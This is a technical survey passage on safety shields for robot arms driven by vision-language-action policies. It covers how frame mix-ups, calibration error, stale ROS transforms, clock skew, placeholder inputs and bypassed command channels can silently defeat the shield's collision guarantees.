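If the software skips or inverts the conversion, the plane shield computes a negative h and blocks the robot, so someone soon looks for the cause. The object shield computes that the obstacle is well behind the hand. With the inverted transform, the policy pushes forward at 0.50 m/s and h rises from 0.90 to 1.00 m as the hand reaches the real obstacle. The bug is therefore hard to notice with the object rule, which most shields around VLA policies use. In AEGIS, an obstacle at −0.40 m might not reach the distance calculation, because the software deletes points outside the workspace as background.

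ROS terminology makes it easy to invert a transform by mistake. Kate and colleagues explain that ROS developers speak of a transform from the parent frame to the child frame, for example from base to camera, even though it converts coordinates from the camera's frame to the base's.

An inverted transform can go unnoticed with some camera positions. One camera in the introductory example sits at 0.90 m and looks back at the robot, with the conversion x = −p + 0.90. Solving for p gives the same formula, p = −x + 0.90, so the inverted transform still gives the correct forward distance. A test that checks only forward distance with this camera would pass, even though the height would be wrong if the camera sits above the base.

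### Axes, quaternions and tools

Two frames can share an origin but have axes that point in different directions. By ROS convention, x points forward, y left and z up in the body frame of a robot or sensor. In a camera's *optical* frame, x points right, y down and z forward. An obstacle 0.10 m in front of the lens has optical coordinates (0, 0, 0.10), and software that reads them as body coordinates places it 0.10 m above the camera.

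Mismatched frames can corrupt directions as well as positions. In three dimensions, the plane rule uses a *normal*, a unit vector perpendicular to the plane. Let n = (1, 0, 0) be the normal, q = (0.60, 0, 0) a point on the plane and p = (0.50, 0, 0) the hand. Then h = n·(q − p) = 0.10, and the shield limits n·v, the speed toward the plane, to 2h. If an axis error rotates n by 90 degrees about the vertical, n becomes (0, 1, 0) and points left. Now n·v is the sideways speed, and h is zero because the hand and q have the same y coordinate. The shield blocks every motion to the left and lets the policy's 0.50 m/s approach through. Its log could contain many interventions, all against harmless sideways motion.

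Software often stores a rotation as a quaternion, four numbers that encode an axis and an angle. ROS puts the scalar part, w, last, whereas the physics simulator MuJoCo puts it first. In ROS, (0, 0, 0, 1) means no rotation. With w first, it means a half turn about the vertical axis, which moves a point 0.10 m ahead of the camera to 0.10 m behind it. In the example above, this error places the obstacle at 0.40 m. The computed distance from the hand at 0.50 m is still correct, at 0.10 m, but the obstacle is on the wrong side of the hand, so h rises when the hand moves toward the real obstacle. Programs often check that a quaternion has length one, but this check misses the error because the order of the numbers does not affect the length.

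The shield must also know which point of the tool it is guarding. An arm usually reports the position of a reference point near its wrist, and the fingers extend beyond it. If they extend 0.10 m and the shield ignores this, it computes h = 0.20 when the true distance is 0.10 m. The fingertips reach the plane while h is still 0.10 and the cap is 0.20 m/s. Hu and colleagues correct for this by adding a fixed offset to the reported position after rotating it with the hand:

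p_ep = p_ef + R_ef · Δp

A new gripper needs a new Δp. Without the rotation, the offset is right in only one orientation. With the hand at 90 degrees to that orientation, a 0.10 m offset puts the guarded point 0.14 m from where it should be. The formula Hu and colleagues print for h measures distance from p_ef, the reported position, instead of p_ep, the centre of the ellipsoid. This is probably a slip of notation, but code that followed the formula literally would drop the offset.

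Agarwal found another gap at the fingertips when comparing the multi-link shield with OSCBF, an earlier filter that covers the robot in spheres. The spheres stop short of the open fingertips. OSCBF had collisions in 48.96% of the moving-object episodes, but this gap may account for only some of them, because OSCBF also differs from the multi-link shield in other ways.

### Calibration error

A transform can have the right frames, direction and axes and still be slightly inaccurate, because *calibration*, the procedure that measures a camera's position and orientation, always leaves some error.

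Suppose a camera looks straight down at the obstacle from a height of 0.80 m, and its calibrated angle is wrong by 5 degrees. The obstacle's computed position shifts by 0.80 × sin 5° = 0.07 m. If the shift is away from the robot, the shield places the plane at 0.67 m instead of 0.60 m. A 5 cm margin reduces the limit to 0.62 m, which still lets the hand go 2 cm past the real plane. If the shift is toward the robot, the limit is 0.60 − 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.48 m, and the shield blocks the hand at its starting position. At this distance, an angular error of about 3.6 degrees uses up the whole 5 cm margin, leaving none for other errors. The shift is proportional to distance, so a check on an object 0.20 m from the lens would show an error of only 17 mm, which might pass.

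Agarwal measured how much protection the shield loses when an obstacle is misplaced. When only the obstacle's ellipsoid was shifted by 25 mm, the shield kept 92.0% of its reduction in collisions, and at 50 mm it kept 72.6%. The loss is gradual, probably because the ellipsoids are somewhat larger than the parts they enclose. The test did not cover shifts as large as the 7 cm in the example. Even with depth data from the simulator, the fitted centres had a median error of 20.8 mm. On a physical robot, calibration error would add to this error.

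Agarwal's shield follows a moving object by adding the displacement it has tracked to the object's original position. A constant offset in the tracker therefore cancels, although an error in the original position remains. An error in the camera's angle does not cancel, so if the calibration is off by 5 degrees about the vertical axis, an object that moves 300 mm ends up 26 mm from its computed position.

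AEGIS merges points from two cameras that view the scene from opposite sides. If one camera's transform is badly wrong, the object appears in two places, and the software keeps only the larger cluster of points, whichever camera it came from. A smaller error would more likely combine the two sets into one oversized ellipsoid and cause false blocks. Comparing the two sets before merging them, with some allowance for the object's thickness, would expose many of these errors.

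### Checking frames in source code

Kate and colleagues built PhysFrame to find frame faults in ROS programs without running them. It makes a variable's frame part of its type, as the unit checkers do with units. A frame type records the frame's name, its parent, the position of its origin in the parent and the directions of its axes. PhysFrame infers these types from frame labels in the code, constants, and *launch files*, the configuration files that start a ROS system and often state where each sensor sits.

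The tool then carries the types through the program and reports any line that breaks a rule. Two positions must share a frame before the program may add or subtract them. A transform must be applied to data in its child frame, and the result is in its parent frame. Data that one component publishes for others must have a frame label. ROS also requires all frames to form a tree, so PhysFrame reports loops and frames with two parents.

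For rotations, PhysFrame records only which axis ends up where. It recognises constant matrices that turn the axes by multiples of 90 degrees and treats every other rotation as unknown. When the program multiplies a recognised rotation by an unknown one, the result keeps the recognised part. The tool can therefore follow a change of axis convention even though the camera's direction is unknown until run time.

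Kate and colleagues illustrate this with code that converts positions from a camera's frame to a map's frame. The map comes from ORB-SLAM2, which maps a robot's surroundings from camera images. By ROS convention, x points forward, y left and z up in both frames, but ORB-SLAM2 uses x right, y down and z forward. A correct conversion rotates the axes into ORB-SLAM2's convention, applies the camera's position and orientation in the map, and rotates the axes back. The developer left out the final rotation. PhysFrame multiplied the three constant matrices in the code, and their product turns forward-left-up into right-down-forward. It reported an error where the program creates the transform, because both of the transform's frames should follow the ROS convention. The fix appends the inverses of the three matrices. Without the fix, if the camera's and the map's axes were otherwise aligned, an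 obstacle 0.10 m ahead of the camera would appear 0.10 m above the camera.

In 180 ROS projects from GitHub, PhysFrame reported 190 inconsistencies, and Kate and colleagues judged 154 (81%) to be real. Most of these concerned labels. In 92 cases the program published data without a frame, and in 29 the name of a transform reversed parent and child. PhysFrame was least accurate on incorrect transforms, the category that matters most for a shield, where 8 of its 17 reports were real faults. It cannot distinguish a change of axis convention from a sensor mounted at a right angle to its parent, which may explain some of the false reports. Kate and colleagues reported 52 of the inconsistencies to active projects and received 18 responses, 15 of which acknowledged or fixed the problem.

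PhysFrame also reported 45 violations of common practices, which it learned from about 2,200 established projects. For example, the transform from the world frame to the map frame usually has no rotation in those projects. The tool enforces a practice only if other projects follow it consistently enough, and the number of violations dropped to 9 at the strictest setting.

A missing frame label can cause another component to compute a wrong position. In one of Kate and colleagues' cases, a GPS driver published positions without a frame. The program that combined them with other sensor data assumed that the receiver sat at the robot's origin, which is wrong if it is mounted anywhere else. A shield that treats unlabelled coordinates as base coordinates would place the example's obstacle at 0.10 m, as in the table.

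### What ROS developers ask about

*Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas, Fonseca and Schmerl, 2024) sorts 228 developer questions from the forum ROS Answers into 12 categories of configuration mistake, with 50 subcategories. One category covers three kinds of mistake with transforms. A transform can be missing, it can be incorrect because of a typo, a misunderstanding of the frame tree or a mistake about the robot's geometry, or two components can publish conflicting values for it. In a related example, a developer running several robots forgot the prefix that gives each robot its own frame tree, so all of them shared one.

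They also found calibration mistakes. Some developers had never calibrated the camera, while others had kept unsuitable default values or entered wrong ones. The researchers filtered the forum's questions by keyword, sampled at random from those that remained, and stopped once new questions no longer changed the categories, so their sample doesn't show how often ROS developers in general make these mistakes.

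Canelas and colleagues then reviewed 18 tools and techniques published between 2018 and 2022. Only PhysFrame and SA4U addressed incorrect and missing transforms, and none addressed duplicated ones, although PhysFrame's check for frames with two parents comes close. Two techniques covered camera calibration, and both need data from the running sensors.

The newer checker in *ECM Contracts* (2026) compares the frame names that ROS 2 components declare. It can still miss a real conflict when a name is not in its table of standard names, because it then falls back on comparing the text. The paper leaves checks against the live frame tree for future work. The checker's rules would also need rewriting for a VLA system whose interface is a plain array of numbers.

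### Frame types in libraries

Frame types work like the unit types in the previous section. *Sguaba*, by the defence company Helsing, describes a library for the Rust programming language that includes the frame in the type of every coordinate and vector, so a program that mixes frames does not compile. A transform's type includes the frames it connects, so chaining two transforms in the wrong order does not compile either. Helsing reports that the library has been "immensely useful" in eliminating coordinate errors in its own software, but gives no figures.

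Another Rust library, *affn 0.1.0* (docs.rs), has separate types for a frame's origin and the directions of its axes. This suits velocities, which usually need only the rotation when converted between frames. Like ROS, *Crate transforms* (docs.rs) keeps a tree of frames that the program searches at run time. It can handle frames that appear while the robot is running, but a wrong frame name is caught only then, if at all.

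None of these types guarantees that the numbers in a transform are right. In Sguaba, the programmer must mark the code that creates most transforms as "unsafe", a Rust keyword for code whose correctness the compiler cannot check. Helsing's *Crate sguaba* explains that a transform with wrong parameters would let the program convert freely between frames and get wrong positions. A reviewer can at least use the keyword to find the lines to check against the physical robot.

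Suppose the configuration file places the camera 0.80 m ahead of the base when it is really 0.50 m ahead. The transform has the correct type and direction, and the program compiles, but the shield computes the obstacle's position as 0.90 m instead of 0.60 m. When the hand reaches the real obstacle, h is still 0.30 m and the cap is 0.60 m/s, so the shield never reduces the 0.50 m/s that the policy commands. PhysFrame would probably accept the transform, because it warns about a sensor's displacement only when both displacement and rotation are zero. A test that shifts the scene by a known amount would also miss the error, since the computed position shifts by the same amount. An engineer could find it by touching a marked point with the hand and comparing the arm's coordinates for that point with the camera's.

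Sguaba's types also leave out time. The gripper's frame keeps the same type as the gripper moves, so a program that combines a measurement from one moment with a transform from another still compiles.

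## Outdated transforms and delayed state

Even with the right frames and accurate numbers, a transform describes only the moment when it was measured. Once the camera, the hand or the obstacle moves, it becomes a *stale transform*, and positions the shield converts with it are wrong by roughly the distance moved since. The first premise of the proof, that x is where the hand is at step k, then no longer holds.

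### How ROS stores transforms

In ROS 2, components publish transforms with timestamps, and the tf2 library keeps them in a buffer. According to the ROS tutorial *Using time (C++)*, tf2 stores a snapshot of every transform for up to 10 seconds by default. A program requests a transform by naming two frames and a time. If the time falls between two entries, tf2 interpolates. For example, if the hand is at 0.500 m in one entry and at 0.510 m in the next, 0.05 s later, a request for 0.03 s after the first entry returns 0.506 m. If the time is later than the newest entry or earlier than the oldest, tf2 raises an exception instead of extrapolating. In the ROS tutorial *Traveling in time (C++)*, a simulated turtle uses timed requests to head for where its target was five seconds earlier.

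Parts that do not move relative to each other, such as a bench and a camera bolted to it, have a *static* transform. tf2 returns the same value for it whatever time the program requests. If someone knocks the camera out of position, tf2 still returns the old value, and the program cannot detect the error from the transform's age because a static transform has none.

A request for the transform at time zero returns the latest available one. ROS describes this as getting a transform "without knowing at what time that transform was recorded". The result includes a timestamp, but the program has to read it. ROS2 Tutorial's *Using tf2* adds that in Python an empty time object equals zero, so a programmer who forgets to fill in the time gets the latest transform.

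The timestamp for which a shield should request a transform depends on what it is computing. Suppose a camera on the hand is at x = 0.50 m when it records a stationary obstacle 0.10 m ahead. Detection takes 200 ms, during which the hand advances at 0.20 m/s to 0.54 m. The transform at the image's timestamp gives the obstacle's correct position, 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 m. The latest transform gives 0.64 m, which is 4 cm too far away. To compute the hand's own position, however, the shield needs the latest transform and should check how old it is.

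### Dead publishers and wrong clocks

Suppose the program that publishes the hand's transform crashes while the hand is at 0.50 m, and the motor controller, a separate program, keeps running. A shield that requests the latest transform gets 0.50 m at every step. It computes h = 0.10 and cuts the policy's 0.50 m/s command to 0.20 m/s each time. The hand reaches the plane after half a second and goes through it at 0.20 m/s. The log shows an intervention at every step, with plausible numbers, and tf2 raises no exception.

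How long this can continue depends on the other transforms in the chain. For a "latest" request, tf2 uses the newest time for which every moving link has an entry, so if one link stops updating, tf2 returns the whole chain as it was at that link's last update. If that link is the only moving one, tf2 will return the old value indefinitely. If other links are still updating, tf2 discards their old entries after about 10 seconds, and the request fails because the links no longer have a common time. In those 10 seconds, a hand moving at 0.20 m/s would travel 2 m.

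A request for the latest transform can also raise an exception before it returns anything. A user in *ros2 tf2 get latest transform not working as expected* reported occasional failures when the processor was busy, even though the transform's publisher was running. If a developer handles the exception by reusing the previous transform, the shield's own code reintroduces the silent failure, because that transform may be outdated and the shield no longer reports an error.

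Requesting a transform for the present time can fail even in a healthy system, because the newest entry is usually slightly older than the present. In *ROS2 lookupTransform()*, a user who did this with a 50 ms wait always got an error about "extrapolation into the future", while requesting the latest transform worked as expected. Switching to "latest" removes the error, but it also removes the warning that a publisher has died. A shield that requests the latest transform can check for this by subtracting the transform's timestamp from the current time and rejecting the transform if it is too old.

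This subtraction is valid only if both times come from the same clock or synchronised clocks. If the sender's clock is 150 ms ahead, a measurement that is 200 ms old appears to be 50 ms old, and a shield with a 100 ms limit accepts data up to 250 ms old. If the sender's clock is behind, fresh data looks old and the shield produces false blocks, which people notice. jxl (2022), in *ros2 lookuptransform to get latest transform*, quotes a comment in ROS code that converts between two time types. One type holds the computer's system time, and the other may hold ROS time, which can come from a simulator or a recording. The comment is an instruction to ignore the difference and "assume the clock used from rclcpp time points is consistent".

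A shield can often detect a fast clock by treating negative ages as a fault. If the clock is 150 ms ahead, a healthy measurement that is 30 ms old appears to be −120 ms old. A check that only tests whether the age is below the limit would accept it.

### From age to distance

To turn an age into a distance, take the conversion R·p + t from the introduction. Let T be the transform's age, v the highest speed at which the two frames' origins move relative to each other, and w the highest turning rate in radians per second. Let r be the *lever arm*, the distance from the turning frame's origin to the point p. In time T, the displacement t changes by at most vT. The rotation turns by at most wT, which carries p along an arc no longer than r·wT, and the straight line between the ends of the arc is no longer than the arc. Adding the two gives:

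position error ≤ vT + r·wT = (v + wr)·T

At 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s, with a lever arm of 0.8 m and an age of 200 ms, the bound is (0.5 + 0.4) × 0.2 = 0.18 m, of which rotation contributes 0.08 m. The bound is larger than the hand's starting distance from the plane.

The values of v and w must be the highest possible over the interval, because a part that was at rest when measured may have started moving since. Using its last measured speed would give a calculated error of zero. For the distance between a hand and a moving obstacle, v must also include the obstacle's speed.

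Solving for T gives the maximum permitted age for a margin m:

maximum age = m / (v + wr)

With a 5 cm margin and the speeds above, the delay can be at most 0.05 m / 0.9 m/s = 56 ms. If calibration error uses 2 cm of the margin, the limit drops to 33 ms.

The bound is a worst case, and the actual overshoot depends on how late the shield brakes. If the shield in the running example always reads a position 200 ms old, the hand crosses the plane by only about 1.3 mm, because it slows down so early that the old positions become nearly correct. With a factor of 10 instead of 2, as in Agarwal's multi-link shield, the shield brakes later. The rule still works when the position is current, but if the position is 200 ms old and the policy pushes at 0.50 m/s, the hand goes almost 9 cm past the plane, close to the 10 cm that the bound allows. A team that switches to the larger factor to reduce interference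 with the policy therefore also needs fresher data.

### Obstacles that move

*Your Model Already Knows* measures what happens when a shield never updates an obstacle's position. AEGIS and similar shields identify obstacles only at the start, because their vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. The paper's own filter instead reads an attention head, a component that weighs parts of the image, inside the π0.5 policy. This head reliably concentrates on the object the policy is about to approach, and the filter treats all other objects as obstacles. If no object clearly stands out, it treats all of them as obstacles. The filter updates the centre of each object's ellipsoid 20 times a second.

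The researchers added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Each obstacle moves between two points in 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared the new filter, which updates the obstacle's position at every step, with one that gets the exact position from the simulator at the start and never updates it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, collisions occurred in 76.3% of episodes without a filter, 70.8% with the fixed position and 26.9% with the new filter. When the obstacles stood still, the filter with the fixed position had somewhat fewer collisions than the new one (20.8% against 27.4%) because its exact starting position remained correct.

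Some of the remaining collisions may also involve outdated data. If the arm hides an object from the camera, the tracker keeps the object's last position. The filter also leaves obstacle velocity out of its constraint, so it treats each obstacle as stationary until the next update. In the running example, with a constraint like this, a plane moving toward the hand at 0.10 m/s would get 5 cm past the hand even with perfect updates, because the shield retreats at 0.10 m/s only once h is −0.05. The filter has other gaps, such as protecting only the hand.

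### A timing budget

A measurement keeps aging after the shield reads it, both while the shield computes its command and while the robot follows that command until the next one arrives. The table gives a delay budget based on the average processing times in *Your Model Already Knows* and on assumed camera and motor times.

| Stage | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Camera exposure and transfer (assumed) | 20.0 |
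| Finding the objects in the image | 19.3 |
| Depth and object centres | 9.1 |
| Identifying the policy's target | 9.4 |
| Solving for the safe command | 11.4 |
| Transmission and motor response (assumed) | 10.0 |
| Holding the command until the next one | 50.0 |
| Total | 129.2 |

At the speeds used above, data that is 129 ms old can be off by up to 11.6 cm. A 5 cm margin would be enough only if v + wr stayed below 0.39 m/s, so the designer has to slow the robot, speed up the processing or enlarge the margin.

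The paper reports a total processing time of 49.3 ms, just inside the 50 ms control step. This is an average over 200 steps on a workstation with two high-end graphics processors, so some steps probably take longer than 50 ms. A timing budget for a safety function should use the longest acceptable time and treat anything longer as a fault.

The policy takes 243 ms to produce a chunk of eight actions. That time does not count toward the shield's budget if the shield takes its own measurements at every step. If the shield reuses the policy's observation, the data is 243 ms old at the first action and 593 ms old at the eighth. At 0.9 m/s, the possible errors are 22 cm and 53 cm.

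### Predicting the present state

One remedy is to calculate where the robot will be when the command takes effect. Suppose the shield last measured the hand at 0.50 m, 200 ms ago, and has commanded 0.20 m/s in each of the four 50 ms steps since. The hand should now be at 0.50 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.54 m, so h is 0.06 and the cap is 0.12 m/s. If the measurement is really 400 ms old and the shield has sent eight such commands since, the hand is at 0.58 m and the cap should be 0.04 m/s, so the shield would permit three times the safe speed.

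*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş et al., 2026) develops this idea for a constant delay between a command and its effect. The filter uses a motion model and the commands it has already sent to predict the state at the end of the delay, then checks the barrier condition at that state. If the prediction is exact, the predicted state behaves as if there were no delay, so the usual proof applies to it. The proof also requires that the robot stay safe during the first delay period, because the filter cannot change commands that have already been sent.

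To handle inexact predictions, Kiss and colleagues add a term that tightens the condition, most strongly near the boundary of the safe set. If a known bound on the effect of the prediction error is small enough compared with this term, the original safe set remains forward invariant. If the bound is larger, the theorem guarantees forward invariance only for a bigger set, which includes some unsafe states.

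They tested the method on a simulated car approaching a slower one, with a delay of 1.2 seconds. With a filter that ignored the delay, the car broke both the distance rule and the acceleration limit. With exact prediction, it met both. When the filter assumed a delay of 0.6 seconds, the car broke the distance rule again unless the filter included the extra term. If there are two constraints, such as keeping a distance and limiting the braking, adding the extra terms may leave no command that satisfies both, even when one exists without them. Kiss and colleagues derive a condition for checking in advance whether such a command exists.

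The filter of Paredes Salazar and colleagues does not need the exact delay, but its prediction horizon must exceed the delay. It predicts the state several steps ahead, assuming the command stays constant, and requires h at that point to be at least a fixed fraction of its present value. In a simulation with a delay of one step, a horizon of one step led to violations and a horizon of three steps did not. In another simulation, the filter's model omitted the tilting motion of a two-rotor aircraft. The aircraft broke its limits with horizons of 40 ms but met them with horizons of 0.1 s for horizontal motion and 0.4 s for vertical motion. The theory covers linear models in which the command stays constant over the whole horizon. In the simulations the filter chose a new command at every step, so only the simulation results support using it that way.

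Both methods predict the robot's motion from its commands. The shield has no commands from which to predict the motion of a person or a rolling object, so it needs a separate motion model or an assumed maximum speed for each.

### Enlarging the margin

The alternative is to accept the error and add a margin to the distance. If e is the largest possible position error, the rule in the running example becomes v ≤ 2(h − e), which is the same as moving the plane e closer to the hand. If the position is again 200 ms old and the hand can move at up to 0.50 m/s, e is 0.10 m. The cap at the starting position is then zero, so the hand cannot approach at all. Prediction permitted 0.12 m/s with the same delayed position because it used the actual commands, which were slower than the worst case. However, the margin stays valid even when the motion model is wrong, as long as the hand never exceeds 0.50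 m/s.

The calculation is harder when the robot has to go around an obstacle. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares two existing approaches, both of which need a known bound on the error. Filters of the first kind check a tightened version of the safety condition at the estimated state, and they tend to permit collisions as the error grows. Filters of the second kind require a command that is safe for every state the robot could be in. If the robot might be on either side of the obstacle's centre line, neither steering left nor steering right suits all of those states, so the robot may slow down or get stuck.

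Rober and colleagues propose a compromise filter that uses the worst case for the part of the barrier condition that does not depend on the command, and the estimate for the part that does. After solving for a command, the filter can run a quick check. Passing it proves that the command satisfies the barrier condition for every possible state. In the running example, the check always passes because the direction toward the plane is the same everywhere. They also trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation, which makes the filter faster and less cautious but removes the formal guarantee.

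In tests on a simulated quadrotor, each method flew 1,000 times at each error level. At a high error level, 17.7% of flights became unsafe with an ordinary barrier filter, and 15.7% with one that adjusts its tightening to the error. Neither of the new filters had any unsafe flights. A filter that covers every possible state had none either, but 2% of its flights ran out of time, and it needed 45 ms per step, compared with 2.3 ms for the compromise and 0.6 ms for the learned version. In a 50 ms control loop, that delay would make the data substantially older.

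The learned filter also ran on a four-legged robot that estimated its position from its own motion. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. With the learned filter, the robot avoided both obstacles in all 10 trials, compared with 7 of 10 with an ordinary barrier filter. The sample is small, and the researchers had set the error bound to cover both the drift and the added error. For errors caused only by outdated data, (v + wr)·T is such a bound, but only if the shield has the correct T.

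### Old data with a fresh timestamp

The age check fails when a component puts a new timestamp on old data, because the calculated age is then small even if the clocks are perfectly synchronised. A camera driver may record the time it sends an image instead of the time of exposure. A program may republish its last value with a new timestamp after its input has stopped. The tracker described above, which keeps a hidden object's last position, does the same if it stamps its output with the current cycle's time.

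The shield can look for such faults by comparing the measured position with the commanded motion. If it has commanded 0.20 m/s for four steps, the measured position should have changed by about 4 cm. If the position has not changed, either the hand is stuck or the data is old, and the shield should not rely on the measurement in either case.

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) applies this principle to camera images. The software uses the joint angles and recent actions to predict where the gripper should appear in the image and how it should move, then compares the prediction with what the camera shows. It also checks for missing motion, lag relative to recent images, and repeated images. If the images are late but still arriving, the software shifts them to match the predicted gripper position and checks the actions that the policy then proposes. If it detects frozen images, it stops the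 robot, sometimes after one short reverse movement.

ActFovea's simulation tests used π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on 40 tasks with 50 episodes each. A delay of three frames reduced task success from 92.6% to 76.2%, and ActFovea raised it to 86.0%. Most of this gain depended on checking the proposed actions; without that check, success was 78.5%. Having the policy replan more often made the problem worse, reducing success to 70.7%. ActFovea did not reduce success when nothing was wrong.

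In a separate test, both cameras kept repeating one image until the episode ended. ActFovea reached what Yu and colleagues call a timely safe failure in all 2,000 episodes, executing an average of two small actions after detecting the fault. A version without the stopping function executed about 259 actions after detection. These counts exclude the motion between the freeze and its detection.

Yu and colleagues also tested a simpler check based on frame age and repeated images. With the three-frame delay, it held the robot permanently and no task succeeded. With frozen images, it held the robot at 96.55% of the policy queries, yet the researchers classed every episode as an unprotected failure because none reached a final stopped state. That category covers all episodes that ended in neither task success nor a timely safe failure, so the robot did not necessarily move dangerously in each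 one. Whether holding is adequate depends on the fallback the robot needs.

ActFovea monitors the images that the policy receives. It offers no guarantee against collisions, and these tests did not use a physical robot. Its comparison also cannot detect a frozen image when the arm is meant to be still, because the image matches the prediction. A person could then enter the workspace without appearing in the image.

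## Missing inputs, bypassed shields and blanket blocking

A shield can compute h from a placeholder when no measurement arrives, or it can fail to receive the action. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report finding both faults in their own system in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. Their robots perform six manipulation tasks in the robosuite simulator, with a shield that they had described as checking every action.

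### A shield that stopped the robot

The shield caps the speed, removes outward motion within 8 cm of the workspace's edge, tests whether the hand is in a forbidden zone, and enforces what the configuration file labels a force limit. If the hand is in a forbidden zone, the shield replaces the whole action with zeros, including any gripper command. On the two-armed task, it zeroes the actions of both arms.

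The first fault was a missing input. The evaluation program looked up the hand's position under the name "ee_pos" and defaulted to the origin, (0, 0, 0), if that name was missing. Another part of the software had the real position but never stored it under that name, so the lookup returned the origin at every step without an error. The origin was inside the forbidden zone, so the shield blocked every action.

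The second fault was in the configuration file, which defined the zone as a 10 cm square centered on the origin in x and y. The shield added its 8 cm margin to each side, making the square 26 cm wide, in the middle of the space where the arm had to work. The test ignores height, so the hand could not pass over the zone. It also ignores the direction of motion, so when the hand is inside the zone, the shield replaces the policy's command with zeros even if that command would move the hand out. In the running example, a hand near the plane may always back away.

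Qin and colleagues then removed the wiring fault by giving the same shield the simulator's true hand positions, but they did not move the zone. For each task, they ran 50 episodes with the shield and 50 without it, injecting bursts of unsafe commands.

| Task | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Actions zeroed by the zone test | Success without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 7,806 | 0 | 100.0% | 0% / 0% |
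| Place | 9,165 | 70 | 97.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Stack | 10,072 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Nut assembly | 8,469 | 152 | 98.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Several objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Two-arm peg insertion | 6,099 | 3,973 | 75.1% | 2% / 0% |

Violations fell by 98 to 100% on the five single-arm tasks, and the shield added less than 0.03 ms of computing time per action. The original evaluation had recorded only violations, blocked actions and computing time, and a shield that stops the robot appears to perform very well on those measures.

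The zero success rates are weaker evidence than they seem. On five tasks the robot never succeeded without the shield either, and four of those had no trained policy and used randomly initialised networks instead. On the sixth, the robot succeeded without the shield in only one of 50 episodes (2%). The share of zeroed actions is much stronger evidence, because hardly any policy could finish a task after losing 75 to 100% of its actions.

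Each fault needs its own assertion. Qin and colleagues propose checking the wiring by asserting that the position given to the shield is the one the environment reports. This assertion would have failed at the first step. They propose checking the zone by asserting that the configured limits allow a trajectory known to be good. The first assertion passes even if the zone is misplaced, and the second can pass with a broken input if the engineer checks a recorded trajectory directly against the zone.

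Fixing only the zone would have made the wiring fault harder to find. With the origin outside the zone, the zone test would have passed every action regardless of where the hand was, so the robot would not have been paralysed.

The training code created its simulated robots without connecting them to the shield, so the shield never ran during skill training. The researchers had described the shield as mediating every interaction between the robot and its environment.

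They present their case only as a self-diagnosis. It proves that such faults can occur together and that a reasonable-looking evaluation can miss them, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Their criticism of the violation count does not depend on that frequency, because it follows from what the count measures.

### Placeholders for missing data

In the running example, the origin is on the permitted side of the plane, so the same default value has the opposite effect. The table shows what happens if the position stops arriving while the hand is at 0.50 m and the policy pushes at 0.50 m/s.

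| Substitute for the position | Computed h (m) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Origin, x = 0 | 0.60 | The cap is 1.20 m/s, and the hand reaches the plane in 0.2 s |
| Last known value, x = 0.50 | 0.10 | The cap stays at 0.20 m/s, and the hand reaches the plane in 0.5 s |
| NaN | NaN | The effect depends on how the code compares numbers |

NaN, "not a number", is a floating-point value that marks an undefined result. Any less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false. If h is NaN, code that blocks an action when h < 0 will therefore let it through, while code that allows an action only when h ≥ 0 will block it. The order of arguments can also matter. In Python, when cap is NaN, min(0.50, cap) returns 0.50, so the policy's speed goes through, whereas min(cap, 0.50) returns NaN.

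Missing obstacles are harder to notice than a missing position, because the obstacle list is also empty when the table is clear. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 121 bugs in interactions among components, hardware and surroundings, taken from ten open-source ROS projects. In one, the collision geometry never reached the scene model that the MoveIt 2 motion planner checks, so the robot could run into obstacles. In another, a camera driver left one dimension of an object's bounding box unfilled. In eight, components used different names for the same channel, so the data never arrived, much like the "ee_pos" fault.

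Geometry can also become incomplete when it changes during a task. A ROS changelog for MoveIt 2 lists an April 2025 fix to ensure that objects attached to the robot update while it moves. A shield using outdated geometry for a held object could protect the hand but let the object hit something.

An independent second check can catch obstacles that a planner misses. *Cumotion*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes a planner that ignored a bookshelf. MoveIt's own collision check then rejected the plan. This works only if the second check doesn't get its obstacle data from the same faulty source.

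Chen and colleagues also found checks that ran when they should not have. One hardware component applied constraint checks while the dynamic calculations were disabled, which kept the robot from executing its trajectory. A navigation program checked for collisions at a point farther ahead than the robot would go, so it gave false warnings near obstacles.

Improper collision detection accounts for 9 of the 121 bugs. The sample contains only bugs that someone had reported, labelled and fixed, so it excludes failures that nobody noticed. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often shields fail.

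### Routes around the shield

The proof also assumes that every action passes through the shield. ROS lets several programs publish on the same topic, a named message channel, so a remote-control program or a recovery routine can send motor commands that bypass a working shield. If the hand is 10 mm from the plane, the shield limits its approach speed to 0.02 m/s. A second program that commands 0.50 m/s for one 50 ms step moves the hand 25 mm, putting it 15 mm past the plane. The shield's log then contains a negative h but not the command that caused it.

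A better design has the motor controller accept commands only from the shield. Where that is impossible, comparing the number of actions the shield checked with the number the motor controller executed can reveal a bypass. A shield that runs 20 times a second checks 1,200 actions a minute, so if the motor controller executed 1,300 in that minute, at least 100 bypassed the shield.

### Exceptions and unsolvable problems

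A programmer may catch errors in the shield so that they do not crash the robot program. If the error handler returns the policy's original action, any error disables the shield for that step, and an error that recurs at every step keeps it disabled. This may go unnoticed if the only sign is a line in a log.

If nothing catches the error, the shield can crash and leave the robot following the last command. Chen and colleagues describe a navigation bug in which an unhandled exception left a robot moving at its last commanded velocity. In another case they cite, a request to cancel a task crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving even after it hit an obstacle. In the forum thread *RegulatedPurePursuitController detected a collision ahead but robot doesn't stop*, a user reports a similar problem with a robot that had no timeout on commands and kept following the last one. Another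 participant doubted that explanation because the controller software already had safeguards for exceptions.

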